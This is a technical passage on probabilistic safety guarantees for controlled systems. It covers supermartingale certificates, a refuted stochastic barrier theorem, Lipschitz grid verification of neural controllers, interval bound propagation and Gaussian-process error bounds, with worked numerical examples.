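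For the deviation x that each step multiplies by 0.5 or 1.2, the function V(x) = x has an expected next value of 0.85x and is at least 20 at the unsafe states, so the risk is at most 1 in 20. The function V(x) = x³ gives a much tighter bound. It still falls on average, because the average of 0.5³ and 1.2³ is about 0.93, but it is at least β = 20³ = 8,000 at the unsafe states, so the risk is at most 1 in 8,000. Both bounds apply to the same system, so a weak bound may reflect a poor certificate rather than a dangerous system.

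The fourth property has to hold only where V is below β. *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) takes this refinement from Harold Kushner's 1967 work. If V is a neural network, a program usually checks the property with a grid and a Lipschitz constant.

### One in a million, fifty times a second

Many methods limit the chance of failure at each step. Suppose it is one in a million and the controller takes 50 steps a second. A million steps take 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

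(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of a failure is about 63%. For a one-hour trip it is about 16%. To bring the one-hour figure down to one in a million, the chance per step would have to be about 5.6 in a trillion.

Independence means that the outcome of earlier steps gives no information about the next one. Without it, the same risk per step can lead to very different total risks. If one car in a million leaves the factory with a defect that causes a failure at every step, the risk over 5.6 hours is still one in a million. If exactly one failure occurs in every 5.6 hours, equally likely at any step, the risk is 100%.

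Disturbances that persist can also invalidate a certificate. In the two-factor example, a single coin toss could set the factor for 17 steps at a time. Each step on its own would still have factor 0.5 or 1.2 with equal probability. But 1.2 to the power of 17 is about 22, so a deviation that starts at 1 would pass 20 with probability at least one half, far above the certificate's bound of 1 in 8,000. The certificate fails because, after one step with factor 1.2, the next factor is no longer a fair toss.

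Cosner and colleagues assume that the disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution. This lets them compute the expected next value from the current state alone. A gust that lasts several seconds breaks the assumption, as does a sensor that always reads slightly high. As with the delayed brakes, engineers can often repair the model by adding the missing variable (here, the wind speed or the sensor error) to the state, so that only independent noise remains.

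### When no guarantee can last forever

Suppose that from every safe state the system has at least some fixed probability p > 0 of leaving at the next step. The chance of surviving N steps is then at most (1 − p)^N, which falls to zero as N grows. Normally distributed noise of constant size, acting on every state variable, always has this effect if the safe set is bounded. (If the safe set is unbounded, a system that moves steadily away from the danger may have a chance of never coming back.)

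A failure that is certain eventually may still take a very long time to happen. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m and 50 steps a second, the vehicle in the lane example leaves its lane after about 22 minutes on average. With 0.1 m, the average is over 100 million years, because the vehicle then leaves its lane only if a disturbance exceeds eight standard deviations. But no realistic amount of testing could show that real disturbances follow the normal distribution that far out, so the second figure depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

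Tkachev and Abate found the exact condition for a guarantee without a time limit. They call a set absorbing if a system inside it stays there with probability one. They proved that, if the safe set is closed and bounded and next-state probabilities vary continuously with the state, the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing set. Permanent safety is therefore possible under unbounded noise if the noise shrinks to zero as the system approaches a target, as it does when the noise is multiplied by the deviation from that target. It is also possible if the task ends at the target, because later disturbances then don't matter. Absorbing sets are difficult to find, and the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) lists computing them for continuous states as an open problem.

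*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) connects the random and the worst-case assumptions. It considers disturbances that can fall anywhere in a closed and bounded set D. The system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if and only if the safe set contains a region that no sequence of disturbances from D can force the system to leave. So even a 1% chance of permanent safety requires a region that is safe in the worst case.

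Their method first computes such a region from the equations and a user-supplied D, without needing probabilities. It then uses sampled disturbances to show that the system probably reaches the region safely within K steps. If each step goes as required with probability at least 1 − ε, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. For ε = 0.001 and K = 10, this is 99%. With a certificate that has 20 adjustable coefficients, the method needs about 67,600 samples for this result, with a one-in-a-million chance that the sample was misleading.

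A guarantee without a time limit is also very sensitive to errors in the model. Tkachev and Abate start with a model in which some states are safe forever with probability one. They then add a small probability δ, at each step, that the system jumps to a random state that may lie outside the safe set. However small δ is, the chance of staying safe forever drops to zero from every state, but the chance of staying safe for N steps falls by at most Nδ. If δ is one in a billion and the system takes 50 steps a second, the chance of staying safe for an hour falls by at most 0.018 percentage points.

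### The published guarantee that failed

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021) presented a theorem with a condition that seemed to keep a system safe forever with probability one despite unbounded noise. In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), Clark and two co-authors showed that the theorem is false.

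The theorem concerns stochastic differential equations, which describe motion in continuous time as a steady part plus noise from Brownian motion. Brownian motion is a continuous random path that changes over any period of length t by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance t, independently of what happened before. Clark uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and requires its expected rate of change to be at least −h wherever h is positive. Without noise, h could then shrink no faster than e^(−t) and would never reach zero. Clark's theorem extends this conclusion to systems with noise.

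The counterexample of So and colleagues is plain Brownian motion, a continuous-time version of the robot at the drop. Let x move as W does, let the safe states be x ≥ 0, and let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x in the safe set, so the condition holds. According to the theorem, a path that starts at zero never becomes negative, but at any given later time it is negative with probability one half. A path that starts at 1 leaves the safe set within one unit of time with probability 32%, and within 100 units with probability 92%.

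The proof's error is in an induction. Clark chooses a small level θ > 0 and follows h from one crossing of this level to the next. While h is below θ, he compares it with a second process U, which has the same noise but drifts downward at rate θ. While h is above θ, U stays constant. Clark argues by induction over these crossings that h is never below U and that U never exceeds θ. U is a supermartingale, so by an inequality related to Ville's, the probability that U falls below any given negative number can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough θ.

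This induction covers all time only if the crossing times grow without limit. For Brownian motion, all the crossing times after the start are equal. The proof, by So and colleagues, uses symmetry. However short a time has passed since the path reached θ, it is below θ with probability at least one half, so it crosses back immediately with probability at least one half. By Blumenthal's zero-one law, such an immediate event has probability zero or one, so here the probability is one. The same argument applies to every later crossing. The induction therefore goes through infinitely many crossings without any time passing, and proves nothing about what happens afterward.

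Clark had used the theorem to derive three further results in the same paper, and a simulation of several agents avoiding collisions did not expose the error. Other researchers relied on the guarantee in five later papers listed by So and colleagues. The failure came from an error in the mathematical argument, which had passed a journal's review, rather than from the assumptions about the physical system.

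So and colleagues could save the paper's other construction, the reciprocal barrier, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, as 1/h does. Its original proof used the same induction. They replaced it with one based on local time, a measure of how much a path lingers at a given level, which does not require listing the crossings. For h itself, this leads to a stronger condition:

m − s²/h ≥ −h²α(h).

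Here m is the expected rate of change of h, s is the strength of the noise in h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Close to the edge, the right-hand side is almost zero, so m has to be at least about s²/h. Plain Brownian motion fails this test because m = 0, but it passes with an added push of 1/h away from the edge.

The push has to grow without limit near the edge, and it has to grow fast enough. With constant noise and a push of 1/√h, the system still reaches the edge with positive probability, as So and colleagues show. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already noted that reciprocal barriers need unbounded control inputs at the boundary. Real motors have limits, so if the noise does not fade near the edge, a designer can get a probability of safety but not certainty. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic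 Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposed a version of Clark's barrier that gives such a probability.

### Guarantees for a fixed number of steps

Cosner and colleagues accept that unbounded noise wins in the end and limit the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. Their function h is again positive inside the safe set, and it has a maximum M. In the simplest case, they require the expected next value of h to be at least αh(x), for some α between 0 and 1. The probability of leaving within K steps is then at most

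1 − (h(x₀)/M) α^K,

where x₀ is the starting state. The proof turns M − h, which is never negative, into a supermartingale by rescaling it at each step and adding a term that shrinks as the deadline approaches. Ville's inequality does the rest.

The bound weakens quickly. For a system that starts at the safest state with α = 0.999, it allows a 5% risk after 50 steps and a 95% risk after 3,000, or one minute at 50 steps a second. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses another common bound, in which the risk after N steps is at most η + βN, where η limits the barrier's starting value and β is the most its expected value may rise at each step. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends its guarantee to unlimited time only where this permitted rise is zero.

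Cosner and colleagues also correct an error caused by a common shortcut. Many controllers compute h at the expected next state instead of computing the expected value of h. For h(x) = 1 − x² and noise with variance σ², the shortcut gives a value that is too high by exactly σ². Their controller subtracts a correction for this error.

They tested it in simulation on a four-legged robot walking along a path 7 m long and 1 m wide, with 50 trials for each of three controllers. The corrected controller left the path least often and by the smallest distances. In several simpler examples, the proved bound was much more pessimistic than the observed failure rate. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) later ran a related method on a real four-legged robot. That method's guarantee also covers a limited number of steps.

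The noise figures for the simulated robot came from 15 minutes of walking under a controller that ignored the edges of the path. Cosner and colleagues counted the difference between their simple walking model and the full simulation as part of this noise. Their bound therefore assumes that the model's errors are like independent random draws, with the same distribution under the new controller. That assumption is doubtful, because a simplified model tends to make the same error whenever the robot is in the same situation.

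### Certificates for stochastic differential equations

*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves a converse result for continuous-time systems. If a system's probability of staying safe over a limited time exceeds the required level, a polynomial certificate of this exists, provided the noise acts in every direction and the safe set has a regular boundary.

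Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train neural certificates for tasks that end when the system reaches a goal. The certificate V has the first three properties listed earlier, but the fourth is replaced by the condition that V's expected rate of change is negative everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe set. A theorem from *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) then implies that, with probability at least 1 − 1/β, the system reaches the goal without first becoming unsafe. This guarantee has no time limit, but V has to decrease in expectation only until the system reaches the goal.

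Their first method divides the state space into cells and computes bounds for V and its expected rate of change on each. Training reduces the total violation, and the certificate is valid everywhere once that total reaches zero. On a pendulum with two state variables, the method certified 95% with about 9,200 cells. The 2024 method needed 49,300 cells but took about a third of the time. On a test system with noise proportional to the state, the 2024 method ran out of memory at three variables, while the new method reached five but took almost 32 hours.

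Kong and colleagues trained a controller together with its certificate for a three-variable model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors. The controller had to take the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight. After about 23 hours of computation, they certified a success probability of at least 95%, and every simulated flight succeeded. The result assumes that the model's equations, including the strength of the noise, describe the aircraft correctly and that the noise is Brownian.

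Their other method checks the conditions only at randomly sampled states. It handled ten variables in under ten seconds and gave a success probability above 99.99%. But the samples show only that the conditions hold on all but about 0.13% of the state space, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the sample was misleading. If V rises on average anywhere in that 0.13%, it is not a supermartingale and the 99.99% figure is unproven.

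## Lipschitz bounds and the step from tested points to whole regions

More random samples would shrink the region where the ten-variable certificate of Kong and colleagues may fail, but would never remove it. A proof that also covers the states between the samples needs the smoothness assumption (A3), usually in the form of a Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a condition requires a function g to be negative everywhere in a bounded region, and L is a Lipschitz constant of g. A program lays a grid over the region so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, and checks that g is at most −m at each of these points. At any other state x, g exceeds its value at the nearest grid point by at most Lτ, so

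g(x) ≤ −m + Lτ,

which is negative if m > Lτ. A finite check has then proved a statement about infinitely many states. The price is the margin m, which has to be larger if the grid is coarser or the function steeper.

### A supermartingale checked on a grid

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2022) applies this argument to neural controllers for systems with random disturbances. The controller has to bring the system to a target region without entering an unsafe one. The paper uses a supermartingale certificate V with a stricter last condition. Outside the target, wherever V is at most β, its expected next value must be lower than its current value by at least a fixed amount ε > 0. Since V starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, this can go on for at most 1/ε steps on average before the system reaches the target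 or V reaches β. Ville's inequality again limits the probability that V reaches β to at most 1/β.

The method uses the loop between learner and verifier described earlier:

1. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a starting controller, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe region.
2. The learner adjusts V and the controller together to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of states. An extra penalty discourages large Lipschitz constants.
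3. The verifier computes Lipschitz constants L_V and L_π for the two networks. The user supplies L_f, a constant for the dynamics model.
4. At every relevant grid point, the verifier checks that the expected next value of V is below V − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1). To avoid sampling error, it computes an upper bound on the expected value by dividing the range of disturbances into small pieces.
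5. States that fail the check join the training set, the grid becomes finer, and the loop repeats until the check succeeds or time runs out.

The constant K bounds how much the expected one-step change in V can differ between nearby states, per unit of distance between them. Take a state x and a grid point at most τ away. The controller's actions at these two states differ by at most L_π τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. Under the same disturbance, the next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at those next states differs by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. This holds for every disturbance, so it also holds for the expected value. V at x may also be lower than V at the grid point by up to L_V τ. These two differences in V add up to at most τK, so if V decreases in expectation by more than τK at the grid point, it also decreases in expectation at x.

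Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with two state variables each, allowing three hours per run. They compared it with an earlier method that proves only that the system reaches the target, deriving a safety probability from that method's certificate afterward. In a separate experiment, they started from controllers with a fifth of the usual initial training.

| Task | Certified probability | Safety derived afterward | Poorly trained controller, repaired |
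|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 93.3% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | Failed |
| Steering between two obstacles | 90.4% | Failed | 80.9% |

All three runs failed when the poorly trained controllers were kept fixed and only V was trained. The successful repairs depended on changing the controller as well, but the pendulum's controller was too poor a starting point even for that.

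In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) later showed that such certificates imply a tighter bound on risk than the first paper had claimed. When V is at most β, a decrease of ε multiplies it by at most γ = 1 − ε/β. If the system needs at least N steps to climb from V = 1 to V = β, the risk is at most γ^N/β instead of 1/β. With β = 20, ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the bound drops from 5% to 3.9%. The improvement matters most when a task has many stages, each with its own controller, because the risks add up.

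### What a margin of 0.05 costs

Let L_V = 2, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 3. Then

K = 2 × (1.2 × (3 + 1) + 1) = 11.6.

If the expected value of V falls by at least 0.05 at every grid point, then τ must be smaller than 0.05/11.6 ≈ 0.0043. The method measures distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates, so the corner of a square cell is one full side length from its center. A square region with sides of length 2, as in the obstacle task, therefore needs 464 cells in each direction, or about 215,000 in total.

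With six state variables, the corner of a cell is three side lengths from its center, so the cells have to be narrower. The grid then has 1,392 cells in each direction, or about 7 × 10^18 in total. At a billion checks a second, the verifier would need about 230 years. The penalty on steep networks helps, but not enough. Halving L_π to 1.5 lowers K to 8, but the grid still has about 8 × 10^17 cells.

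Nor can V be as flat as one likes. It has to rise from at most 1 at the initial states to at least β at the unsafe ones. In the obstacle task, these regions are 0.7 apart at their closest, and a probability of 90.4% requires β ≈ 10.4, so L_V has to be at least 9.4/0.7 ≈ 13. (A steeper V usually also falls faster from step to step, so the grid does not have to become finer in the same proportion.)

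If the true L_f is 1.5 but the user entered 1.2, the true K is 14, and with τ = 0.0043 the grid argument needs a margin of 0.060. The check at 0.05 still succeeds because the verifier uses the K it was given, but it no longer proves that V decreases at points between the grid points. V could rise there by up to 0.01 per step on average, so the guarantee no longer holds for all future time. Someone who knew the true constant could still derive a time-limited bound, which with β = 20 would allow a 5% risk at the start and 57% after 1,000 steps. They could also refine the grid to about 314,000 cells and repeat the check. But nothing in the verifier's output shows that either is necessary.

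### Constants that can be computed and one that can't

Two of the three constants in K belong to networks whose weights are known. A typical network alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two inputs. Each matrix stretches distances by at most a factor that a program can compute from its entries, and the product of these factors is a Lipschitz constant of the network.

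The product is often far too large. For example, a network that makes two copies of its input, applies a ReLU to each, and subtracts one result from the other always outputs zero. Its smallest Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product is 2. Such an overestimate makes the grid finer than necessary, but the proof is still valid.

The third constant, L_f, is a property of the physical system. In the experiments, the researchers could calculate it from their equations, as Zhou and colleagues did with K_f. For the linear system, the published equations give a smallest valid L_f of 1. For the pendulum they give about 8.4, because a change in the motor command strongly affects the velocity one step later. The constant for a real pendulum may be larger.

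Without equations for the system, engineers can run it from every grid point and record where it goes. The survey by Samari and colleagues states the resulting guarantee as a theorem. The theorem requires samples that leave no gap larger than the assumed spacing, a margin larger than the spacing times L, and an L that is valid for the whole condition, including the unknown dynamics. The measurements supply the values at the grid points, but L must be obtained separately. Collecting the data is also a practical problem, since someone has to put the system into a prescribed state hundreds of thousands of times. The survey therefore describes the approach as suited mainly to simulators.

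### Why data give only a lower limit

A simple way to estimate L_f is to divide the distance between the next states by the distance between the starting points for every pair of recorded transitions, then take the largest ratio. Without measurement noise, every ratio is at most L_f by definition, so the estimate is either exact or too low. The grid argument needs a value that is not too low.

Suppose engineers measure a function at 1,001 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and get zero every time. The function could be zero everywhere, or it could have a narrow peak of height 0.01 between two neighboring points, with a slope of 20 on each side. A higher peak between the same points would be steeper and would also fit the data. These data alone therefore set no upper bound on the function's Lipschitz constant.

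Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, considers noisy measurements and also concludes that data can't provide an upper bound if some points remain unsampled, because the constant is a maximum over the entire space. Data can provide a lower confidence bound, which is below the true constant with a chosen probability. Keslin sets out to prove that this bound approaches the true constant as the number of randomly placed measurements grows, provided the noise is normally distributed. Lowering the confidence level raises the bound, and at a low enough level it will probably exceed the true constant. This is a reasonable way to get a cautious estimate, but an engineer with 10,000 measurements can't tell from convergence in the limit how far off the estimate is.

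Another method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) needs a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics as prior knowledge and describes how to estimate one from recorded transitions:

1. Draw n random pairs of transitions and note the largest ratio among them.
2. Repeat this m times to get m such maxima.
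3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a family of distributions with a finite upper end, to the maxima.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate.

Unlike the largest observed ratio, this estimate can exceed every ratio in the data. It extrapolates from how closely the maxima cluster, which relies on the steepest parts of the system following the same pattern as the parts the data cover. A narrow peak that no pair sampled does not affect the fit. Recordings made under an old controller also contain only the states it visited, and the new controller may visit others.

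### The CLEVER score and the staircase

A 2018 dispute about image classifiers concerned this weakness. Researchers wanted to know how much an image has to change before a classifier's answer changes. Attacks give only an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score estimates a lower limit. It samples the network's steepness at random points near the image and uses extreme-value theory to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. A network that appears flatter should tolerate a larger change.

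Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a counterexample. It puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, easily fooled network, so that each input is rounded to one of 255 levels per unit. The combined function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled slope is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER was not meant for such functions, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which give the function a Lipschitz constant. If the ramps take up one ten-millionth of the width, 1,000 random samples miss all of them with probability 99.99%, even though the slope on the ramps is ten million times what it would be without the staircase.

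Goodfellow added that similar failures can occur by accident. Some network components flatten out so much for large inputs that the computer rounds their slope to zero. The score doesn't show when this has happened, so a user with a good result can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the network's values before the final flattening step, and that with many random samples it is "likely to escape the region of masked gradients." It treats networks with staircase layers as a separate problem. The reply answers the worry about typical networks fairly well, but it concedes the main point by saying only "likely", because a proof needs a number that is certainly large enough.

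A neural network's weights determine where its ramps are and how steep they get, so the product of the matrix factors would have accounted for them. A physical system has no weights to inspect, so engineers can find a steep ramp only by measuring there or by understanding the physics.

### How many samples a good estimate takes

With a further assumption, it is possible to say how many samples are enough. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyzes the worst case, in which a function reaches its greatest steepness at a single point. To measure that steepness, two samples have to land close to the point, on opposite sides of it and nearly in line with the steepest direction. With n uniform random samples in d dimensions, the chance of missing the constant by more than a tolerance δ is at most

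3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where κ depends on the dimension. To push this below 5%, n has to be about 4.1/(κδ^(2d−1)). For δ = 0.1, that is 4,100/κ in two dimensions and 410 billion/κ in six.

These numbers are discouraging in the same way as the grid sizes. Any result like this also has to assume that the steep region is not too narrow, since otherwise the hidden peak between the samples would be a counterexample. In effect, it replaces an assumption about how fast the function changes with one about how fast its slope changes. The new assumption may be easier to defend for some machines, but someone who knows the machine still has to make it.

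### Impacts and friction

Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. One example is a ball that falls at 2 m/s and rebounds at half its speed, in a model that advances in steps of 0.01 s and ignores gravity within each step. If the ball starts 20.1 mm above the ground, it is still falling at 2 m/s after one step. If it starts at 19.9 mm, it has bounced and is rising at 1 m/s. The starting heights differ by 0.0002 m and the next velocities by 3 m/s, a ratio of 15,000. This ratio grows without limit as the two heights approach 20 mm from opposite sides. The same problem arises each time a walking robot's foot hits the ground.

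Dry friction has the same effect. Suppose it takes 10 N to start a 1 kg block sliding, but friction is only 8 N once it moves. The block stays at rest if the push is slightly less than 10 N and accelerates at about 2 m/s² if it is slightly more. An arbitrarily small difference in force across this threshold therefore changes the velocity after 0.01 s by about 0.02 m/s.

Continuity alone doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz bound either, even on a closed and bounded set. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its average slope between 0 and x is 1/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Water leaves a tank through a hole at a speed proportional to the square root of the depth, so a model of a nearly empty tank has this problem. In their 2023 paper, Žikelić and colleagues mistakenly write that any continuous function on a closed and bounded set is Lipschitz continuous.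 The mistake does not affect their theorems as long as users treat the Lipschitz constant as a separate assumption, which the paper lists among its requirements.

The controller can also cause the difficulty. The braking filter switches abruptly from the requested acceleration to full braking, so it has no finite L_π and the formula for K does not apply. The algebraic braking proof still holds.

A proof can handle jumps if the model specifies where they occur. In a hybrid model, the ball has one smooth equation for falling and another for rising, and a verifier can use the grid argument separately for each. The verifier has to check both outcomes for cells that might contain an impact. A modeler can instead replace the hard ground with a stiff spring, which makes L_f finite but large. With L_f = 1,000 and the other constants as before, K is about 8,000 and the two-dimensional grid has about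 100 billion cells.

### Bound propagation

Newer methods avoid much of this work by computing with whole cells instead of single points. Interval arithmetic starts with a range for each input and works through a formula one operation at a time. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and applying a ReLU gives a range from 0 to 1. Bound propagation applies this process through every layer of a network. The resulting range holds for every state in the cell, so the verifier needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a margin for the states between grid points. Žikelić and colleagues already used bound propagation in 2022 for the conditions on initial and unsafe states.

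The computed ranges can be much too wide. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. So the way a formula is written can determine whether a proof succeeds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which an expression must not be positive. When the expression is written one way, its computed range extends up to 1.5. After an algebraic rearrangement that changes none of its values, the upper end is exactly 0 and the proof succeeds.

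They used the rearranged form to train a controller for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. They certified contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially, in a suitable measure of distance, as long as they stay well inside the certified region. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. They divided the region into only 100 pieces, whereas a ten-dimensional version of the grid in the worked example would have more than 10^33 cells. For each piece, the condition involves a matrix with 100 uncertain entries. The extreme values of these entries have over 10^30 combinations, but a theorem from 1994 reduces the number to check to 1,024.

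The result is much weaker than a safety proof. It assumes that the quadrotor's smooth equations are known and that there are no disturbances. It also does not show that the quadrotor stays in the certified region. In simulation, some trajectories left the region, although the controller brought them back. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave a guarantee of staying in the region, along with limits on the control inputs, to future work.

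The cell-based training method of Kong and colleagues also relies on interval bounds. It splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighboring cells that satisfy the conditions easily. On the test system with noise proportional to the state, it needed about 600 cells for two variables, 7,300 for three, 61,000 for four and 342,000 for five. These counts are far smaller than a uniform grid's, but they still grow too fast for large systems.

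They do assume that the drift and noise terms of their equations have a Lipschitz constant, but they use this assumption to ensure that the equations have exactly one solution. The check never uses the constant's value, so a user of this method can't invalidate the proof by entering 1.2 instead of 1.5.

The user has to enter a formula for the dynamics instead, since interval arithmetic can only work through operations that are written down. The program can then compute, without L_f, how much the next state varies within a cell. A wrong formula makes the computed ranges wrong for the real machine, just as a wrong L_f would. If engineers know the machine only from measurements, they have no formula for the gaps between the data points, so they need a Lipschitz constant after all, or some other knowledge about the system, such as monotonicity. Monotonicity would confine all the next states from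 a cell to the range between those from its lowest and highest corners, but measurements alone can't prove that the real machine is monotone.

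## Statistical bounds on the error of a learned model

Engineers who know a machine only from measurements can also use statistics to cover the gaps between data points. These methods estimate the model error e, or a similar bound, from data and attach a probability to it. Each relies on an assumption that the same data can't confirm.

### The confidence band of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process fits a function to data and computes how uncertain the fit is at each point. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which expresses how closely the function's values at x and x′ are related. A common choice is exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)), which equals 1 when the two points coincide and is close to zero once they are several length scales ℓ apart. From noisy measurements of an unknown function f, the method computes a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near the data and approaches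 1 far from them.

The confidence band consists of all values within βσ(x) of the prediction. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review several formulas for β. For normally distributed noise with variance λ ≤ 1, one of them becomes

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points. With probability at least 1 − δ, the band then contains f at every x and after every new measurement. This is a strong result for a certificate, because βσ(x) can serve as the error e at all states at once. A program can compute everything in the formula except B.

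B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of size that depends on the kernel. The function f is a weighted sum of kernel-shaped bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), and its squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of bumps. One bump of height 3 has norm 3, and two of them far apart have norm √18 ≈ 4.2. A function with features much narrower than ℓ needs large weights that nearly cancel, so its norm is much larger. For the kernel above, a norm of at most B implies that |f(x)| never exceeds B and that B/ℓ is a Lipschitz constant of f.

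### Expanding a certified region by experiment

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use such a band to enlarge a certified region while the system is running. They split the dynamics into a known model and an unknown error. The user supplies a bound on the norm of that error, the Lipschitz constants, a Lyapunov function V and a starting controller that works in a small region around the target. The dynamics themselves must be deterministic, although the measurements can be noisy. The algorithm repeats four steps:

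1. It fits a Gaussian process to all the transitions recorded so far. V at the real next state is then at most U, which is V at the predicted state plus L_V βσ.
2. It adjusts the controller, a neural network, to reduce both its running cost and U.
3. It looks for the largest c such that U < V(x) − Kτ at every grid point where V(x) ≤ c. Here K is the constant from the earlier grid argument and τ is again the largest distance to a grid point. The set V(x) ≤ c is the new certified region.
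4. Among the states in this region and the actions with U ≤ c, it picks the pair with the widest band. It drives the system to that state, tries the action and records what happens.

An experiment can't take the system out of the region, because V at the next state is at most U and therefore at most c. Afterward, the certified controller brings the system back toward the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both hold for every experiment and every certified region throughout the process. They also prove that an idealized version of the algorithm eventually explores everything that can be reached safely, up to a chosen accuracy. The practical version lacks this exploration guarantee because finding the best controller exactly is intractable.

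They tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The known model understated the mass and omitted friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. But they set β to 2 because the theoretical value is so conservative that it slows learning. With this setting, the band holds with high probability at each state separately but not at every state at once, so the theorem does not cover the experiment. The evidence that the final region was correct is a comparison with the true region, which they could compute because they had the pendulum's equations.

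### How people choose B

Fixing β in this way is common. Fiedler and colleagues studied SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 that tunes a controller on the real machine and tries only settings whose performance should stay above a threshold h. Every implementation they knew of set β by rule of thumb, to a value such as 2, 3 or 4. They also searched the mathematical descriptions of the norm for a way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a machine, and found none.

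Their experiments used random test functions with a norm of 10, so the right value of B was known. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average. This was a hard test because, by their description, the measurements came from a quarter of the interval on which they checked the band. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with δ = 1%.

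| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 | Lipschitz rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe trial, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Performance reached, relative to the best possible | 89% | 89% | 82% | 77% | 91% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, so an average unsafe rate below 1% for B = 2.5 does not show that it holds. On the worst function, 13.4% of the runs were unsafe. Choosing a very large B to be careful also causes problems, since more than two thirds of the runs never started when B was twice the correct value.

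Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm bound B from data. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and sets B near the top of the range of their norms. With 99% confidence, B is valid with probability at least 90%, provided the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions, but these, like the random functions, were sums of randomly placed bumps. The method tuned a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real function, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about it.

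### Is a Lipschitz bound easier to justify?

Fiedler and colleagues propose a safety rule that does not use B. Suppose a trial at setting x gave a measured performance y, the noise is never larger than E, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the performance. The rule then allows a setting x′ if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

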